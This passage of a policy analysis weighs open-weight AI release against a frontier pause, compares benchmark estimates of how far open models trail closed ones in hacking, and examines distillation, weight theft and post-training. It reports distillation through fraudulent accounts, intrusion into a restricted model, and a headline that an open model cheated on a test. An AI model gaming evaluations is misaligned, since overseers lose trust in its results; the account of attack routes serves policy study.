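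*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a general version of vetted access, in which developers promote access to some models, manage access to others and deny it by default to the rest. Defenders usually need more mature security to get access to more capable models. A small hospital might therefore wait longest, although the paper suggests developers could use extra controls to admit more defenders.

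The letter's list of signatories is weak evidence about security, because the companies have commercial interests in the outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits when more models need its chips, while Anthropic, which did not sign, makes its money from closed models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

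### Saxe's argument from numbers

Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how they use it and how fast. He wants companies to offer their best cybersecurity capabilities widely through closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He expects attackers to avoid services that watch and block them, so defenders would gain more. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but thinks it is more dangerous for Chinese-controlled models to run commands on servers throughout the democratic world.

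He claims that defenders have the advantage partly because they outnumber attackers and have more chips. But most of those chips belong to a few large companies, and a cloud provider's chips don't protect a town council unless someone pays for the council to use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that many of the largest American technology companies will pay for the most advanced defences because their business depends on security. Poorer organisations often can't afford those defences.

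Cost could limit even well-funded defenders. In 2025, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that the best models might become too expensive for defenders to run on everything they need to protect, while attackers could still afford to probe part of it, according to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

Defenders' control over software is a stronger part of Saxe's case. When a software maker finds and fixes a flaw before release, every customer benefits, including those with no security staff. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An attacker could use one of the flaws it missed, but most attacks take several steps, and defenders may detect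 the attack at any of them.

Checking new software does not repair systems already in use. Saxe lists other common weaknesses, including administrator pages open to the internet, accounts protected only by a password, and old software with known flaws. He wants defenders to focus on using AI to fix them. Much of that work could go ahead during a pause, because organisations often already know about these weaknesses but have not fixed them.

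Saxe argues that attackers adopt AI slowly, noting that models able to help trick people into giving up access have been available for a few years without transforming attackers' operations. That is mildly reassuring, but those models were weaker than today's. If the reason is slow adoption, a long pause would give attackers time to learn to use the models they already have. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe discussed how states could post-train open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons. Monitoring by closed-model companies would not detect that.

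### Testing models before release

Amodei replied to the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and agreed with the signatories that open models widen access and give customers more control. His greatest concern is that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second concern is misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

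He asks for three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

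Only the testing requirement directly concerns access. The other two would slow followers' training of stronger models, which Amodei says would also indirectly reduce misuse. He supports slowing the leaders too. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists him as a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared the day after his statement. In September, Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress.

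These positions are compatible. If the leading companies alone slowed down, chip controls would hold followers back, and mandatory testing could catch a dangerous model before its weights became public. Supporters of open weights can also support a slowdown. For example, OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and Altman later backed Amodei's call to slow down.

Testing would have to be global, as Amodei accepts, because people everywhere can download a model released in a country without tests. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger it too. In August, however, the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

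His other proposals have had mixed results. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported new American rules in November against renting advanced chips remotely, which lets Chinese developers train models on hardware they cannot buy. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by October, although Anthropic had added its own technical protections.

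### Strengthening defences first

Others doubt that either wide release or restriction should be the priority. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026), a commentary from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, appeared after Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected companies and the US government imposed export controls on it. The commentary argues that restrictions work only briefly, because open-weight models trail the frontier by six to nine months. On that estimate, anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos within a year.

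The Stimson Center would put more money and attention into repairing software and strengthening infrastructure. It says restrictions draw resources away from this work and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It also criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency.

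Early results from Mythos support its emphasis on repairs. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, confirmed 1,587 serious flaws and disclosed about 530 of them to the software's maintainers. By 22 May, the maintainers had fixed only 75. Several asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they could not keep up.

Large companies coped better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This suggests that restricted access can help well-resourced defenders, at least for a time, and that the shortage of people to fix flaws is worst in projects that many organisations depend on but few pay for.

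The Stimson Center's claim that restrictions take resources from defence is harder to support. A government could restrict a model and also pay for repairs, and the proposed budget cut does not show that restrictions used up the money. The commentary assumes that more dangerous models are inevitable, so it doesn't address whether a pause could allow more time for repairs.

### Does broad access favour defenders?

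The open-weights letter and Amodei's statement agree on more than the public argument suggested. They differ most on what happens when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone.

| Question | Open-weights letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from broad access? | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Attackers are at least as likely to gain more |
| Does openness improve safeguards? | Yes, because more people can examine and test models | Not necessarily; it may make safeguards harder to develop |
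| What about biology? | Not discussed | Attackers may have a strong advantage |
| When should restrictions apply? | In response to real and demonstrated harms | When tests before release show a danger |

Amodei objects to the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The Microsoft letter makes a weaker claim, that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more from them. But the signatories need something close to the stronger claim to justify publishing a model better than any that attackers can already obtain. If attackers already have an equally good model, another release gives them little and may help defenders a great deal. The signatories' argument is therefore weakest for the release of a model more capable than any existing open-weight model.

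The two sides may not be far apart on hacking. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the balance between attack and defence "may be more tractable in cyber" and that there was some hope defence could keep up with enough investment. He is much less hopeful about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders must detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In his July statement, he said this would take several years even in the best case.

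Scott Alexander is less worried about biological attacks. On Astral Codex Ten, he notes that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. He expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, which would give governments time to react. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that an enormous attack might come without a smaller one first. Slower progress would make an early warning more likely, so his reasoning partly supports a pause.

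For hacking, researchers could test the disputed claim by repeating the Mythos study around the release of a strong open-weight model. They would need to count successful break-ins as well as repaired flaws, and to report results for large technology companies separately from those for hospitals and councils. If repairs increased and break-ins at hospitals and councils did not, the evidence would favour the letter. If large companies became safer while hospitals suffered more attacks, wide release would have moved the harm to those least able to prevent it. The study would be difficult because victims often don't know which model an attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

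For biology, the evidence has to be gathered before any attack. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps people without specialist training, and exercises can measure how much the same model speeds up detection, vaccine development and distribution. If a model greatly reduced the skill needed for an attack but took only a few weeks off a response lasting years, Amodei's doubts would be justified for that model. The signatories would have a good reply if the model sped up the response enough to contain an outbreak, including in countries with weak health systems.

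## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Both sides of the argument over a pause rely on the capability lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier, but estimates of that lag for models released since 2023 range from three to ten months. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers test and how they calculate the lag.

### Months, points and the direction of the count

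Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one number. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

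The gap in score is the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led it by about 6 points, with a score of 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, and the gap grew to almost 8. Kimi K2.6 was still only five months behind, because the new release didn't change the date when a closed model first passed its score. A new best closed model widens the gap in score immediately, but the gap in months grows only if open-weight models then take longer than usual to catch up.

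Those five months are a backward-looking gap, measured from the best open-weight model back to the closed model it matches. Defenders would rather know the forward-looking gap, the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that until it happens. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro's forward-looking gap was still growing after five months.

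The forward-looking gap would matter most during a frontier pause, because it is how long attackers would wait for a downloadable model as good as the best closed one. Past gaps are an imperfect guide to it, because a pause would leave followers with no new closed models to distil.

### Epoch AI's general index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap in score of about 7 points. When it repeated the estimate for January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

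A lag of four months looks short beside that comparison because Epoch AI used a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore pass even if it is probably the weaker of the two. If the rule required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

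Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals just under seven months of progress. By this rough check, the stricter estimate of six months fits the gap better than the headline figure of four.

Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months since 2023. Earlier in that period, some of the best open-weight models were American, so Chinese models trailed the frontier by more than open-weight models as a whole did.

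The index measures general ability, including mathematics and programming, but a model can be closer to the frontier in one field than in another. Hacking tests are a better measure of the gap in the abilities that matter to attackers.

### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. Its first analysis of the open-weight lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), covers two Chinese models: GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April.

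AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks in skills such as cryptography, attacking websites, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

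GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

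AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

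AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the simulated attack. The seven-month figure is also less certain than the four-month one, because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

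AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened. But the earlier figure comes from internal evaluations, and the later one from only two models. The lag on Epoch AI's general index grew slightly over a similar period, so open-weight models may have gained on the frontier faster in hacking than in other fields.

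The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 a task and GLM cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

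An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it could never get past a particular step. At equal cost, the measured lag might therefore shrink more on the narrow tasks than on the long attack.

Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, but AISI could still complete the evaluation. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier for both open and closed models to attack than a well-protected company. The results are therefore better evidence of the gap between models than of the chance of a successful break-in.

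CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was well below the strongest closed American models. According to a summary by Tabbit, CAISI found the model's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's result on narrow tasks. The agreement between the two government testers makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 more credible, at least for short tasks.

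### Wider measures of hacking ability

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a second index, which covers only hacking. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. They are less informative about finding new flaws, and only one explicitly tests defence. The index includes results from AISI's tasks and simulated networks, so it is not fully independent of AISI's work.

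*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used this index to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This is near the top of AISI's range, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because the models and the mix of tests are different.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a paper from Lyptus Research, measures a model's hacking ability by estimating how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, that was a little over three hours. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5, released in February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

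By coincidence, this measure has also doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. If both figures are right, GLM-5 could manage tasks about half as long as those the best closed models could. An attacker limited to the open-weight model would have to break a long operation into shorter pieces or do more of it by hand.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
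|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Best available since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI (2026) | General ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | Length of hacking task | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
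| Barry, October 2026 | Combined hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag can vary with the choice of tasks, even when the model and the tester stay the same. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model four months older on hacking and to GPT-5.2, six months older, on general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. AISI's two kinds of test gave GLM-5.2 lags of four and seven months. Attacks on real organisations usually take many steps, so AISI's seven-month figure may be the better guide to them, although it rests on fewer tests.

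Token limits matter because a model given more tokens can try more approaches. When Lyptus Research reran the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A study that gave closed models high token limits and open-weight models low ones would make the lag look much longer than it is. AISI avoided this by giving every model the same limits.

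The measured lag is too short because it leaves out closed models that nobody outside the company can test. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist, and it notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models. Even for released models, the lag is measured from the release date, although the developer may have had the model for months. A pause would freeze the true frontier, including unreleased models, so followers would be further behind than the published lags.

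Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly eight to ten months on benchmarks with private test data, but by only four to six months on those with public data. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on public tests.

Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured copy can score below the original. Several of the private tests are also not completely private. But developers can't tune their models to a particular hospital's network, so if tuning to public tests explains most of the difference, the lag in real attacks is probably nearer the private figure.

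### Have open-weight models matched Mythos Preview?

All but one of these estimates end before open-weight models had much time to catch up with the two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI said these two models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

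Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If open-weight models stayed six months behind that trend, they would match GPT-5.5 around the start of 2027 and would take about 13 months, until roughly May 2027, to match Mythos Preview.

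Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic thinks it has already closed much of the distance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) compare it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without human help, and write that models of this kind "have now arrived". Kumari (*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

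On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent of tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for mandatory testing of open-weight models, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But it also has a commercial reason not to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival is to its own product.

Z.ai's own results are less clear. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark, just ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

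Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5. These scores count partial progress towards an attack, whereas Anthropic's comparison counted only complete attacks. According to its technical notes, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai pooled everything the model achieved on each task over three rounds, which tends to give a higher score than averaging the rounds. GLM-5.3 may therefore trail Mythos 5 on partial progress by more than these scores suggest, although it nearly equals Mythos Preview in complete attacks.

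The gap looks bigger on longer attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

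Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of its runs on the same benchmark, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. GLM-5.3's success rate was at most 23 per cent if Irregular gave it equally many attempts at each scenario, because it never completed the other ten scenarios. GLM-5.3 has therefore not matched Mythos Preview on this benchmark, unless Irregular changed the scenarios between the two tests.

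Epoch AI's hacking index is consistent with this, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August announcement is January or February 2026, earlier than either of the April models. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. About four months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model probably came close to it at building complete attacks from known flaws in one kind of software, but the open-weight model has not been shown to match either April model across a whole operation.

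AISI could test the wider claim directly by running GLM-5.3 on its simulated networks under the same limits as before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. If GLM-5.3 finished both networks about as often, open-weight models would have caught up with the April jump in months. If it stalled partway through The Last Ones, as GLM-5.2 did, the match would be limited to shorter tasks.

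Ten attempts are too few to separate models of similar ability, so AISI would need to run more. It would also need to state which version of Mythos Preview it used for comparison, because Epoch AI found that an early version was much weaker, close to GPT-5.5. CAISI's provisional hacking score for Kimi K3, another open-weight model, has a different weakness. As CAISI acknowledges, the score rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

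A test of how well models find flaws would have to use software that they had not seen in training. When Irregular planted flaws in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so memorisation does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3. But two models that have both memorised the original code could score similarly even if one were much better at finding flaws in a company's private software.

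## How capability spreads after frontier training stops

If frontier training stopped, followers could still train on the answers of existing closed models, steal those models' weights, get better results from the models they already run, or train new ones more cheaply.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a follower developer sends a closed model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model (the student) to imitate them. The answers can show how to work through a problem as well as the solution, which saves the follower much of the expense of hiring experts to write examples. The follower can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, both of which help with reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The current dispute is about distilling a competitor's model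 in breach of its terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought skill at programming and using software tools, which is also useful in hacking.

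Anthropic then made a similar accusation against a much larger company, Alibaba, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies. It names six Chinese developers and calls distillation the "critical core" of their work. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

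Closed-model companies can ban suspicious accounts, share information about them and make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Bans alone achieve little, because new accounts replace the old ones. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Even without enforcement, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which relays a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents.

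### How much of the short lag distillation explains

The number of exchanges shows how hard a developer tried to copy a model, but not how much its own model improved. The American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Their advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may well have distilled other models, but the mistake is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's broader conclusion.

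The agencies say the six developers extracted billions of tokens. That is little compared with the trillions developers typically use in pre-training, but a lot for post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, draws the same distinction in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. He expects measures against distillation to hinder the post-training of interim releases, and limits on rented computing power to hinder the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

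The evidence is mixed on whether Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Moonshot denies that they did and credits changes to the model's architecture. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers said the American claims lacked evidence. Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source, because Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 so soon after Fable's release. However, The Insider's Russian-language report, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that its training data included Claude's outputs, though Moonshot could have picked up some of them from the public web.

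Better evidence came in November, after American companies had made distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter said stronger safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. Moonshot also slowed down and began distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

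Both articles draw on the same Reuters reporting from anonymous sources. If that reporting is right, distillation was saving these developers time, and they could not immediately replace it with their own research. The effect will be harder to isolate from now on because new American limits on renting chips abroad, which came into force on 19 November, may cause further delays.

Distillation may explain less of followers' progress in hacking than in other skills. When the British and American government testers compared models on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, although Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 lags in hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples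 of that skill. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, but copying is a weaker explanation in this case. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected that model's answers on a large scale. Z.ai probably relied on its own training, perhaps with help from weaker closed models. If so, developers behind the frontier can build some hacking ability even when they can't copy it, and a pause that left them without new models to distil would slow that ability less than their general progress.

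### Distilling a model that no longer improves

Distillation would continue during a pause, because the leading companies would still sell access to the models they had released. A follower could keep collecting a closed model's answers and retraining its student model on them until the student was about as good as the closed model. After that, more answers would add little, because the closed model's answers to problems it cannot solve are mostly wrong, and training on wrong answers does not produce a stronger student.

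The limit is approximate because a developer can combine the best answers from several closed models. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot distilled models from four American companies. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to go further, but it then has to find the improvements itself.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In a long pause, followers would eventually have no new model to switch to. Distillation would help them reach the old frontier but would give them less and less help in passing it.

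A pause would also give companies more time to improve their safeguards, but followers could use that time to collect more answers from the same model, and they would keep everything they had already collected. A company could prevent distillation of its best model by not offering it to customers, but most defenders would then go without it too.

### Stolen weights and unauthorised access

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer's filters block. The thief needs enough chips to run the model but does not have to train it. The thief could also distil the stolen copy without limit, because the developer could no longer ban accounts or alter answers.

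RAND, a research organisation, studied how to prevent such thefts in a 2024 report. RAND notes that stealing the weights gives a thief the benefit of everything the developer spent on data, methods and computing power. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each attack would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and it defines five levels of security. The range matters because protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence agency.

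Nobody has publicly established that a state has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The reported breach involving Mythos Preview in April 2026 was less serious because the intruders could use the model but did not get its weights. A small group gained access through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor and that the group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from leaked information. The group had used the model continuously, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

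Anthropic could still cut off intruders who depended on its servers, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights. But the incident shows a risk of sharing a restricted model among defenders, since each additional partner or contractor is another possible way in. Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access, and Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that the Trump administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to admit 70 more. During a pause, defenders would have a good reason to ask for wider access to the strongest existing models, and granting it would raise the risk of a leak.

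A pause would make a stolen model more valuable. At present, a stolen copy of the best closed model may stay ahead of every open-weight model for only about half a year. If a pause lasted three years and held followers back, the copy could remain near the frontier the whole time. A state could justify spending much more on the theft, and it would have longer to recruit an employee or wait for a mistake.

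A pause would also give companies more time to secure their current models, which they now have to do while building the next ones. They could keep the weights on fewer machines, give fewer employees access to them and test their defences repeatedly. This would have some commercial cost, because a company that can't sell a better model will want to sell the current one more widely, which may mean placing copies in more data centres.

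A stolen model would become more valuable as soon as a long pause began, but improving security would take time. The risk of theft may therefore be highest in the first months, unless companies strengthen their security beforehand. Most criminals would not benefit directly if a state stole a model, because the state would have good reason to keep it secret. But if someone put the stolen weights online, the effect would be the same as an open-weight release.

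### Getting more from an existing model

Attackers can also get better results from an existing model through post-training, which can strengthen a narrow skill. It works especially well when a computer can check each attempt automatically, as in many hacking exercises, where an attempt to enter a test system either succeeds or fails. Post-training still requires chips, suitable exercises and skilled engineers. A state or a follower developer has all of these, while a small criminal group usually has to wait for someone else to publish the improved model.

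Agent software is the program around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide a long job into steps. If a model fails because it loses track of its plan, better agent software may let it finish the job without any change to its weights. The software is easy to copy once someone publishes it, but it can't make up for every ability the model lacks.

More computing power per task lets a model work longer or make more attempts. In tests by Lyptus Research, a higher token limit more than tripled the length of hacking task that GPT-5.3 Codex could manage. At the rate new models have improved on that measure, the same gain would take about ten months of frontier progress.

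Some of that gain may have come from giving the model a second try at tasks it had failed. The gains also stop on some tasks. For example, GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack despite a large token limit.

A frontier pause would slow these improvements only if it also restricted post-training. Otherwise, it might speed them up. Engineers who could not train a larger model would have more time to improve the current one. Their work would also stay useful for longer, because no successor would replace the model a few months later. Defenders could use many of the same improvements, especially those the leading companies made to their own closed models.

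Z.ai's recent releases show how a developer can respond when its next large model is late. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times, but the improvement may be smaller in practice. It is also unclear how much such work could improve a model over several years, since no model has stayed at the frontier for that long.

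### Cheaper training runs

Followers can also train new models, and the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls as training methods improve. Three estimates of this gain in efficiency are about 3 times, about 6 times, and 16 to 60 times a year. At 3 times a year, a developer can reach the same level a year later with a third of the computation.

Suppose that training a model at today's frontier takes 100,000 chips for five months, close to Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If later developers use the same kind of chip for the same five months, the number they need falls as follows:

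| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 |

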